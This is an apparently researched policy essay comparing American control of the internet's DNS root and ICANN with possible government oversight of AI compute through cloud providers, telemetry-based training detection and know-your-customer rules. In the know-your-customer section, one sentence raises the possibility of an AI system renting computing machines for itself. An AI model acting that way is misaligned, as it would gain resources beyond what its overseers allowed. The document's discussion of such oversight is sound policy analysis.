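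Postel described this as a test, but people who followed the episode disagree about whether it was. According to *DNS root redirection test*, a message on an internet history mailing list, staff at Network Solutions, which held the master copy, had been talking about declaring independence, and Postel was trying out a contingency plan. Another message on the list, *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, objects that his original announcement mentioned a transition, not a test. Its writer also has a taped interview in which Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's internet adviser, says Postel suggested the word "test" to save face. Either way, Postel could move part of the root simply by asking, and he moved it back after Magaziner objected. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) reports that the US government also blocked his global institution and threatened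 him with criminal sanctions if he did not give way.

In June 1998, NTIA's policy statement set out the US government's plan for a private non-profit corporation to manage names and numbers and introduce competition in registration. Neither governments nor intergovernmental bodies would take part in management, and the US government would withdraw by 30 September 2000. The corporation became the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), based in California.

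### What the contract allowed

The US government had no statutory authority over the DNS, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* points out. Its power came from agreements, including one that authorised ICANN to perform the IANA functions and another under which Verisign, which had taken over Network Solutions, maintained the root zone file. For each new domain, ICANN decided on the change, NTIA approved it and Verisign edited the file. The Congressional Research Service calls NTIA's role clerical and says that NTIA never refused a change.

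NTIA could also have given ICANN's contract to someone else. Farrell and Newman describe the contract as an implicit veto, meant mainly to stop other states or international organisations from taking over ICANN. The US government never used the contract to remove a hostile country's domain, but it did sometimes put pressure on ICANN. In 2005, after many complaints from the American public, a Commerce Department official asked ICANN to delay a proposed .xxx domain for pornography, which ICANN didn't approve until 2011. Other governments also disliked .xxx, so US pressure was not the only cause of the delay.

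The Commerce Department had explicitly refused to put protections for free expression into its arrangements with ICANN. Some American politicians later argued that the contract had protected free speech online, which Mueller considers practically the opposite of the truth. Governments also influenced ICANN through its Governmental Advisory Committee. In 2013 the committee demanded special safeguards for more than 200 proposed domains, such as .health and .games, although the applicants had already applied under published rules. The United States and Australia were among the countries that pushed for this. ICANN's board negotiated for 11 months and largely gave in. So governments did try to use central control of names to control what people did with them, but through an advisory committee rather than the American veto.

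### Giving up the contract

The US government's temporary role lasted 18 years, partly because few people trusted ICANN. Interviewed in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* (Hendrix, 2025), Mueller recalls that ICANN put off electing board members for three years, sidelined the critics who then won seats, and later abolished the elections. US officials concluded that they could not give up their role yet. Other governments asked why one country should approve changes to a list that every country used.

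At an ITU conference in late 2012, many of them pressed the United States on this contradiction. A few months later, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much internet traffic the agency was collecting. The surveillance made American control of any part of the internet harder to defend, even though it had nothing to do with the ICANN contract. In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took its place.

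Two years of negotiation followed. Under the final plan, ICANN took over NTIA's role as overseer, and a new affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers, took on the daily work. ICANN also had to accept new accountability rules, including ways to remove its board. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans said that President Obama was giving the internet away to Russia and China, and four states sued to stop the handover. A federal court in Galveston, Texas, rejected their request, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. Strickling (2016) confirmed this the same day in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*. ICANN stayed in California and remained subject to American law.

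### Russian domains and American seizures

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, help revoke the security certificates of sites in those domains, and shut down the root servers in Russia (Digital Watch, *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*). Ukraine also wanted the RIPE NCC, the regional registry for Europe, to withdraw Russian IP addresses.

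ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, answered that ICANN works to keep the internet's identifiers out of politics and has no authority to impose sanctions. The RIPE NCC pointed to its existing position on such disputes, the head of its North American counterpart told network operators in *ICANN Response* (Curran, 2022).

If ICANN had agreed to Ukraine's request, people outside Russia would gradually have lost access to sites with Russian domain names. Inside Russia, the authorities could have told internet providers to use a copy of the root zone that still included .ru. Other governments would have learned that ICANN could remove a country's domain, and some would probably have prepared their own root zones. Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever* reports that Mueller regards the refusal as evidence of ICANN's neutrality. It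 is decent evidence, but a request from Ukraine is easier to refuse than an order from a US court would be.

US courts do authorize the seizure of individual domain names, and since 2010 American officials have seized many thousands in cases over counterfeit goods, copyright, gambling and other offences. A judge issues a warrant, and officers serve it on the registry that runs the top-level domain, which for .com is Verisign, in Virginia. Verisign changes its record for the name (step 3 of the lookup above) so that visitors reach a government notice instead of the site. This can be done even if the site's owner, its servers and the registrar that sold the name are all abroad. In 2012, for example, prosecutors in Maryland seized bodog.com, a gambling site's domain name that had been registered through a Canadian registrar.

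In early 2011 U.S. officials seized two domain names from Rojadirecta, a Spanish site that linked to sports broadcasts and that Spanish courts had found lawful. The site continued under domain endings that no American registry controls, such as .es. The government dropped the case and returned the names in August 2012.

Seizures continued after the IANA contract expired because they depend on Verisign being within reach of American courts, not on the contract. In 1998, NTIA had sought comments on a similar idea, which was to make everyone who registered a name accept the jurisdiction of the courts where the registry was based. American trademark owners liked the idea, but foreign ones protested that it would make US law the law of the internet. To some degree, US law came to govern at least .com anyway.

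Laura DeNardis, another scholar of internet governance, described this pattern in *Hidden Levers of Internet Control* (2012). Governments that cannot easily control what people publish turn to the internet's infrastructure, and the private companies that run it end up carrying out public policy. Cloud providers would have much the same role if governments used them to enforce rules on AI.

### Watching a network and cutting others off

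Farrell and Newman, two political scientists, have a theory of when a state can use private networks in this way. Many global networks come to depend on a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to join where others already are and large operators have lower costs. A state with authority over a hub can collect information that passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where a few guards could watch every inmate. It can also deny others use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions able to use that control.

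Their clearest case is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly to avoid depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions used it, and leaving had become impractical. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States obtained payment data from SWIFT. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions, which the United States had urged. SWIFT could therefore be used both to monitor payments and to cut off banks, as long as America and Europe agreed.

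On the internet, by contrast, the United States used only the panopticon effect. About 300 undersea cables carry 97 per cent of traffic between continents, and many of the largest internet companies are American. The NSA could compel these companies to hand over foreigners' data, and it copied traffic from cables and exchange points. But the government had promised to leave online business largely alone, and it had no agency that could order internet companies to cut off a foreign state. Successive presidents also thought an open internet served American interests. Domain seizures are a minor exception, since they cut people off, but only one domain at a time.

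The theory partly fits AI compute. Cloud providers can keep records on their customers and stop serving them, and the largest providers are under American jurisdiction. The Commerce Department also has an agency with long experience of restricting exports, whereas it had nothing comparable for websites. But cloud providers are less central than SWIFT. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks use it, while a developer who rents from Amazon gains little from Amazon's other customers and can also rent from Google. Farrell and Newman note that states can't easily apply this kind of pressure through the oil market, which has many suppliers and no single point of control. Compute falls between SWIFT and oil because it has few large suppliers, but one can often replace another.

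Chip owners might also use this power themselves. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as a condition in which "an actor" can exploit its position in a network for bargaining advantage, a wording that could include a company. Google and SpaceX compete with some of the developers who rent their chips, whereas ICANN is a non-profit that never competed with the owners of domain names.

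### The root and AI compute compared

| | Root zone and IP addresses | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The US government paid for the research and held the early contracts | Companies bought most of the chips with their own or borrowed money |
| Reason for concentration | Everyone needs the same record | Large data centres are very expensive, and big owners have lower costs |
| Sharing | Anyone can copy the root zone at almost no cost | A chip busy with one job is unavailable for others |
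| Legal basis of state power | Contracts, without a statute | Laws and regulations that bind private owners |
| Effect of withdrawal | Names stop working, but the machines behind them keep running | The job stops, though the customer may continue elsewhere from a saved copy |
| Building a substitute | Easy to build, useless until others adopt it | Slow and costly to build, useful even to a single owner |

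The difference in origin affects what a government can do without new law. In 1998 US officials could attach conditions to names and addresses because government contractors managed them. Amazon and Microsoft own their data centres, so a government has to pass a law, use an existing one, or persuade them. It can put conditions on machines it pays for, but these are a small part of the total. The EU has pooled public supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and in 2024 it amended the rules so that "AI Factories" could offer this capacity to European users to train AI models. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this as proof that large-scale public provision is no longer hypothetical, but adds that the users still do not govern the machines.

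Legislation would also give a government firmer powers than NTIA had, because NTIA relied on a contract that bound only its parties, and its powers ended when the contract did. A law can cover every owner above a certain size, including companies that have never done business with the state.

There is only one official root, so a name that ICANN deletes from it cannot be listed in another. No single owner of compute has comparable power to refuse service. If all five hyperscalers had refused the same developer at the end of 2025, other owners would still have held about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, more than three times what OpenAI was using. A company of OpenAI's size could not simply have moved to these chips, because most were busy, many were unsuitable for a single large job, and some were in China. But 100,000 H100s, less than 2 per cent of that stock, would have been enough for a month-long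 run of 10^26 operations. To stop such a run, a government would have to reach many smaller owners as well as the hyperscalers.

The two resources also differ in what it takes to replace them. A country that feared losing its place in the root could copy the file in minutes, but persuading the rest of the world to use its version would be nearly hopeless. Replacing rented chips would take a country or company years and many billions of dollars, but its data centre would work no matter what anyone else did. A threat to withhold compute is therefore strong at first and weakens as the target builds its own. Farrell and Newman saw signs of this in China, where the government reconsidered its dependence on foreign chips after the United States moved to cut the telecoms company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018.

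Decisions about compute are also harder to make neutrally because compute is a rival good. When a government reserves chips for one user, other users can't have them, whereas adding a country's domain to the root takes nothing away from other countries. NTIA could therefore approve changes to the root for 18 years without choosing between applicants, but an agency that controlled access to compute would have to choose between them or write rules for doing so.

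### How far the comparison helps

Like the internet's critical resources, AI compute came to depend on a few organisations under American jurisdiction that did not set out to build an instrument of foreign policy. The internet's history suggests that other countries will resent American control of compute even if officials seldom use it. By the time of the Snowden revelations, NTIA had never refused a change to the root, but this did little to reassure other governments. A government may also find a temporary power hard to give up. NTIA meant to leave within about two years but stayed because the body that was to replace it wasn't ready.

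For a government that wanted to act through cloud providers, domain seizures are a closer precedent than control of the DNS root. In a seizure, a court orders a private American company to stop serving one customer, wherever that customer lives, and the company complies. Rojadirecta got around this by moving to a domain ending outside American control. An AI developer might similarly move to a data centre outside American control, although 100,000 chips are much harder to find than a new domain name.

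Some people want to copy ICANN itself. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents it as a success in governing global technology because it brings governments, companies, engineers and civil society into the same process. The paper finds in it several of the principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that manage shared resources well, such as clear membership, monitoring and graduated penalties. This reading is generous, given that ICANN abolished its own elections. It also overlooks a reason for ICANN's success that would not apply to compute. Nearly everyone benefits from a single list of names, including governments that distrust each other, so they have a reason to accept ICANN's decisions. If a similar body denied a developer compute, neither the developer nor a government that wanted it to succeed would gain anything by complying.

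Mueller, who runs the Internet Governance Project, draws a different lesson. According to the project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), he argues in his book on the end of US control that private governance has insulated the internet's registries from struggles between states, and that non-state bodies look like a viable alternative to national control of other digital technologies. He would therefore use the precedent to argue against government control of AI. The Ukrainian case supports him on the registries. But ICANN is supposed to be independent of the companies that most want new domains, and no comparable body stands between cloud providers and their customers, so if governments stayed out, the owners of the chips would make the decisions.

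Mueller also doubts that AI is a suitable thing to govern. Mueller's *It's Just Distributed Computing* describes AI as a varied set of machine-learning applications that run on a worldwide system of computers, networks and data. On this view there is no single resource to control, and *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2025) warns that attempts to find one either are infeasible or centralise power in ways that could backfire on their supporters. This is a good objection to rules for AI in general, but a weaker one to rules for the largest training runs, which do depend on an identifiable resource.

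He told Hendrix that freely available models also undermine territorial control. Countries may say they do not want the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, but anyone can copy them. Like the root zone file, a finished model is easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. For training, this seems the better analogy, because both are physical inputs that a state can count and withhold. But uranium has few ordinary uses, while the chips in a cloud provider's data centre may be training a frontier model for one customer and choosing advertisements for another.

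## What can a cloud provider see and do?

A cloud provider knows who pays for its chips, how many each customer has, and for how long. It can also measure the electricity and network traffic the chips use. None of this requires opening a customer's files. Heim and colleagues argue that such information would let providers play four roles in regulating frontier AI: securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Providers already secure their sites and keep records for business reasons. Most of the technical doubts are about verification.

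### The four roles

A finished model is a set of files that a thief can copy, so security starts with the data centres that hold them. The provider guards the building, updates the software built into its hardware, keeps customers' systems apart and runs firewalls. Customers have to protect their own accounts, code and data. Heim and colleagues think that if both do this well, they can stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. A government could set a higher standard by law, as the United States does for data centres that hold medical or defence data. This would make models harder to steal without requiring the government to learn anything about how customers use them.

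The provider records each customer's name, payment details, rented chips and hours of use. Most of this is already in its billing system, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of technical tools for regulators, also states that existing data covers the core indicators. A government could receive totals that show how compute use is changing across the economy. After an accident or a crime, investigators could also use the records to trace a model back to the customer who trained or ran it, much as they use bank and phone records.

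Verification means comparing what a customer has declared with what the provider can observe. Suppose a developer says it used a large cluster to train several small models, each too small to require reporting. The provider checks whether the pattern of use fits, asks for an explanation if it doesn't, and refers the case to a regulator if the explanation is poor. This gives the regulator a way to check developers' own reports. The 2023 executive order required developers to report their training compute and safety test results but specified no way to confirm them. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

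A provider can begin enforcement based on its own findings or on an instruction from the authorities. It might withhold a large cluster until the customer shows a permit, slow or pause a job, or close the account. It already has the technical means to do all of this to a customer. Stopping a particular model is harder, because the provider would have to know which model is running, which currently requires looking at the customer's code or data.

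### What the provider can observe

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several large and small ones. They found that providers hold a good deal of relevant information, though some of it is easier to falsify than the rest:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can a customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
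| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Usually, for maintenance | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, the model | No | Does not apply |

The billing data is the most reliable, but it is the least informative about what the customer is doing. The provider also designs the network, so it knows which machines can exchange data fast enough to work on the same training run. Providers meter the traffic entering and leaving a cluster, which can suggest whether machines outside the cluster took part in the run.

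### From chip-hours to operations

Compute accounting is the estimation of how many operations a customer used, or could have used. It can begin with nothing more than a bill. Suppose a customer rented 20,000 H100s for 60 days:

- 20,000 chips × 1,440 hours = 28.8 million chip-hours
- 28.8 million × 3,600 ≈ 1.04 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 1.04 × 10^11 × 10^15 operations a second ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

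This is the most computation the chips could have done at 16-bit precision if they had run at peak speed without a pause. The limit covers all the customer's jobs combined, so no single job on this cluster can have used more computation.

The total is just over 10^26 operations, but real training is slower. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre puts typical utilisation for language models at 20 to 60 per cent, which would make the total 2.1 to 6.2 × 10^25. The customer therefore seems to have stayed below the threshold, unless it trained with 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second in that format, so the range becomes 4.1 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. A bill does not show the number format. Where jobs in different formats share a chip, the Joint Research Centre recommends assuming the smallest format, though this may overstate the total. A provider that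 has only a bill could do the same.

A provider can narrow the range by measuring how busy the chips were. AI chips have built-in counters that record the instructions they carry out, and the flow of data to and from memory gives another estimate. Power draw also helps, although it does not rise in proportion to the work. Even a perfect count of operations would give only an upper bound on the compute used in a training run, because some operations may have served another purpose.

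Heim and colleagues recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer might do part of a training run with another provider. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster in this example performs 8 × 10^18 operations a second and would reach 10^26 in about 145 days. A 60-day rental at that rate could be part of a reportable run.

Estimates of how many chips a training run needs are easy to get wrong. Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, but if each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second, about 38,000 would be enough. A regulator who used the higher number to decide which customers to examine would miss some that could cross the threshold.

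The Joint Research Centre still prefers this method for regulation to the formula based on parameters and training tokens. In 23 cases where developers had published enough to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) likewise accepts reasonable estimates, but says developers should document how they made each one so that they can't choose a convenient number.

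### Telling training from inference

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a customer is running. One clue is what the customer rents. A customer who wants tens of thousands of chips on a fast network is more likely than others to be planning a large training run, but could also use the same cluster to run a popular chatbot.

The machines' behaviour is better evidence. In a large training run, the chips stay busy at a fairly constant level, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. A chatbot constantly receives questions and returns answers, and demand for it varies. Training also takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers number formats an unreliable signal. Some people have hoped to use them because they thought training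 needs more precise numbers, but developers have trained large models in 8-bit formats too.

The best evidence available to Heim and colleagues in 2024 came from university computing clusters, where classifiers had reached 95 per cent accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads. They warned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

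*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a later, larger test. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips routinely provide, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, though it did worse on some deliberately disguised jobs. On kinds of chip that the researchers had left out when they built it, the classifier was over 99 per cent accurate for ordinary jobs.

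The classifier wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of non-training work as training. Suppose a provider applies it to 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs, and the error rates stay the same. The classifier would catch nearly all 20 but also flag about 30 other jobs, so three in five alarms would be false. That would be tolerable if the provider only questioned the customer after an alarm, but such alarms would be a poor basis for stopping jobs automatically. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the provider would miss more training runs.

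Rahman and Tajdari used machines with no more than eight chips, whereas a frontier run may use 100,000. They expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because traffic between chips adds signals, and their classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of training spread over several chips. That makes sense, but a working cloud serves far more varied customers than any of these experiments represented.

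### Whole machines and encrypted computing

A provider's own software can read the chip's counters on a virtual machine. On a bare-metal machine, the provider would have to trust counter readings that pass through the customer's system, but it can still attach instruments to the network and the power supply.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier used only the current to distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the software adjusts the model's parameters, a step in which the chip spends most of its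 time moving data through memory.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to check a customer's declaration. He first recorded the chip doing the declared work, which was inference and idling, and then had a program flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training. The method depends on a complete and honest first recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the program flagged the chip almost every time it was idle, and when he included some training, the program could miss later training.

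With a good recording, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At this rate, 10,000 chips with separate monitors would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to combine the signals from many chips before acting on them. Kimpson tested only one small model, with 168 million parameters.

A meter on the whole building's power supply would be simpler to install. In large training runs, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, in a cycle of roughly a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, searched for this rhythm in simulated data with two or more power readings a second. They detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Other work with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm,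 and nobody has yet tried the method on measurements from a real data centre of this kind.

In confidential computing, the processor uses encryption to keep a customer's code and data in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Recent chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel offer this. The provider can still count chips and hours, measure power and see how much data moves between machines, so compute accounting is still possible. It cannot inspect the model or the training data, but large providers already promise not to do that without permission, except for maintenance or when the law requires it.

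Confidential computing could also allow more detailed checks. The processor can issue a signed statement about the software it is running, so a customer might prove that it ran a required safety test, or left a certain dataset out of training, without showing anyone the model. Heim and colleagues noted that nobody had fully validated such techniques in commercial use.

### Privacy and trade secrets

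Customers have reason to object to this monitoring. They trust cloud providers with personal data and valuable secrets, and records collected to make AI safer could be used for other purposes. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans well enough. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, for the view that customer checks by cloud providers are incompatible with privacy rules and other regulation.

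One reply is to monitor very few customers. The hypothetical customer with 20,000 H100s would have paid about $79 million at the average price specialist clouds charged in October 2026. Anyone who can afford that is almost certainly a company, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. Heim and colleagues would exempt everyone else. They say a 2024 US proposal to check the identity of every foreign cloud customer, whatever the customer was doing, may be too broad.

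A frontier developer may not want competitors to know how many parameters its model has or how much data it used. The Joint Research Centre points out that figures on hardware are usually less sensitive. A competitor who knew only the total number of operations could calculate the product of parameters and tokens, but not either number. The Joint Research Centre would also let developers report averages for the whole cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, so complete logs would be unwieldy as well as intrusive.

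The provider could also keep most records to itself and report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, as Heim and colleagues propose. This limits what the government learns, but the customer still has to trust the provider. Confidential audits would reduce the need for trust on both sides, if they can work at this scale.

The privacy of the monitoring depends largely on how detailed the measurements are. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as content-agnostic, meaning they show the physical effects of a computation but not what it is about. That is fair for nine readings taken a second apart. But Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier studies in which researchers recovered a neural network's design, and even its parameters, from physical signals. A probe that takes millions of readings a second could therefore expose the secrets that regulators promise to leave alone.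 It would be sensible to limit the detail by law, because the building meter needs only two readings a second and Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed almost as well with only one reading in 256.

These replies work best for rules on large training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers having providers report customers who use more compute to run a model than its developer used to train it. It concedes that this would be more intrusive, because someone would have to find out what the compute was for. Monitoring what users ask a model to do would be more intrusive still, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* doubts that providers could do it legally and affordably at the necessary scale, even with privacy-protecting techniques.

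### The cloud or the chip maker

A government could avoid much of this intrusion by acting through chip makers, which need to know only who is buying. It would also deal with fewer companies and reach buyers who use their own chips instead of renting.

A chip sale is hard to undo. Over five years, a buyer of 100,000 H100s could complete about 60 training runs of 10^26 operations without asking the seller again. If the buyer turns out to be a front, the authorities have to find and seize the chips, whereas a cloud provider can close a customer's account. A provider can also approve work one month at a time.

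Rules applied through cloud providers can also be more precise and adaptable than export bans, according to Heim and colleagues. An export ban typically covers a type of chip and a list of countries or companies, so a hospital and a weapons laboratory in the same country face much the same restrictions. A cloud provider could rent 500 chips to a foreign university but refuse to rent it 50,000.

This flexibility requires somebody to watch the rentals for as long as they last, and the provider has to be willing, or legally required, to act on what it finds. A chip maker can help with that. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" of countries in which access to the best chips would depend on oversight of the companies that rent them out. They also warn that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners make the best chips.

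## How would customer checks and reports to government work?

American banks must verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but American cloud providers have no general duty to do either, though they usually check that large customers can pay. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed both duties for companies that rent out AI compute. The idea and its name, know-your-customer (KYC), come from banking. The US government has since tried several versions of its own, none of which matches the paper's plan.

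### Egan and Heim's scheme

The duty would apply only above a compute threshold, so ordinary customers could rent as before. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which outside researchers put at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. In 2023 that would have covered only a handful of models, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 at about that scale. Egan and Heim expected something like this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. It might rise as society got better at coping with such models, or fall as developers learned to get the same results with less compute.

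A customer's compute use adds up over time, so a provider can't always tell at the start who will reach the threshold. Egan and Heim think this matters little in practice, because anyone who wants thousands of linked chips has to negotiate with sales staff, and the provider can carry out its checks then. For customers who approach the threshold gradually, they suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of it, and cutting off anyone who reaches it without passing the checks.

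A warning gives less time when the cluster is larger. If the threshold is 10^26 operations and the chips run at 40 per cent utilisation, a customer with 20,000 H100s would take 29 days to get from the 80 per cent warning to the threshold. A customer with 100,000 would take about six days, and one with 1.4 million would take ten hours. So for the largest clusters, the check has to come before the rental starts.

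To check a company, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning any individual who has substantial control over the company or holds at least 25 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. If a little-known start-up wanted 30,000 chips and a foreign holding company owned most of its shares, the provider would have to find out who owned the holding company and check that person's identity against official registers. It would also have to ask what the chips were for and whether the start-up planned to sublet them.

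Egan and Heim hoped a new Treasury register of beneficial owners would make this easier. It opened in January 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A provider would now depend more on documents the customer chooses to hand over.

Once the rental is under way, the provider would keep records, including records of the customers it turned away, and watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose. It would rely on chip-hours and the layout of the network and would not look at code or data. Most customers would never appear in a report to the government. The provider would report only those that fit a "high-risk" profile, which might include:

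- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American technology
- owners, directors or heavy data traffic that link the customer to a country of concern
- money from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than today's leading models needed

The last item would flag an honest American developer that was ahead of its competitors. That seems deliberate, since one aim of the scheme is to warn officials of sudden advances. Egan and Heim also mention the possibility of an AI system trying to rent machines for itself, which would be difficult without incorporation papers.

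The reports would go to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The unit could order a provider to pause or end a rental, fine providers that ignored the rules, pay rewards to whistleblowers and make spot checks. Egan and Heim worry that it would know much less than the companies it supervised, and they want it to bring in outside researchers so that it does not simply adopt the industry's view.

### What banks' experience suggests

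Bank rules against money laundering give investigators a lot of information, but their effect on crime is harder to see. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2023, which investigators use to trace money and find suspects. In 2011, however, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities worldwide seized probably around 0.2 per cent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That figure is discouraging, though seizures are an incomplete measure because the checks may also keep some criminals away from banks.

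The rules are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance cost financial institutions $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate may be high, because it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services. FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, so the banks bear nearly all of the cost.

A scheme limited to frontier-scale compute should be far cheaper, since it would involve a few dozen customers rather than hundreds of millions. Spending $100,000 to investigate one customer would add about 0.05 per cent to the $190 million cost of renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations. Cost is a much stronger objection to rules that cover small customers. Those rules would also slow orders, because a provider that hands over a single chip within 90 seconds could not do so if it first had to verify a passport.

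The history of the Bank Secrecy Act seems relevant to compute. Regulators barely enforced its reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after they fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Egan and Heim conclude that an AI scheme would need real penalties from the start.

Evasion also rose. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. An AI developer might similarly divide its work among accounts or providers. This is harder than splitting a bank deposit, because a large training run works best on tightly linked chips in one place. A single provider can look for related accounts, but providers would have to share information to spot a customer who uses several of them, and US antitrust law may restrict that. Egan and Heim propose official guidance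 on what competitors may tell each other. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

The analogy with bank reporting is weak in one respect. Money laundering is a crime, and banks have decades of examples of what it looks like. Training a very large model is legal, so many reports from cloud providers would describe an unusual customer doing something lawful. Such reports are of limited use unless officials know what they are looking for. Banks also have an incentive to report too much, because a missed report can bring a fine while a needless one costs them little. Cloud providers would have the same incentive, and their evidence may be worse because even a good training detector can raise many false alarms.

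### Two executive orders and two proposed rules

The US government first became interested in cloud customers because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 (the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021)). It directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also allowed the department to restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreigners or countries. The order didn't cover American customers because Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency.

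President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 extended this to AI. Under the same emergency law, providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Biden notified Congress that day in *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (White House, 2023), which tied the reporting requirement to the emergency behind the 2021 order.

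For American companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to describe their security measures and the results of safety tests. Anyone who owned a cluster above a threshold of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and computing power. That threshold is equivalent to 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or about half as many in 8-bit formats. A smaller cluster could still train a reportable model by running for longer, and then only the developer had to report.

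In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement both orders' provisions on foreign customers. According to the National Law Review, American IaaS providers and their foreign resellers would need a written programme for identifying customers. They would have to ask each customer enough to tell whether it, or any beneficial owner, was foreign, and then verify the foreign ones. The proposal had no minimum size, so someone in Portugal renting one small virtual machine would have to be verified, while an American company renting 100,000 chips would only have to show that it was American. Egan and Heim's scheme, which relies on a compute threshold, would do almost the opposite, but they had also suggested combining the two approaches, with light checks for all customers and thorough ones above the threshold.

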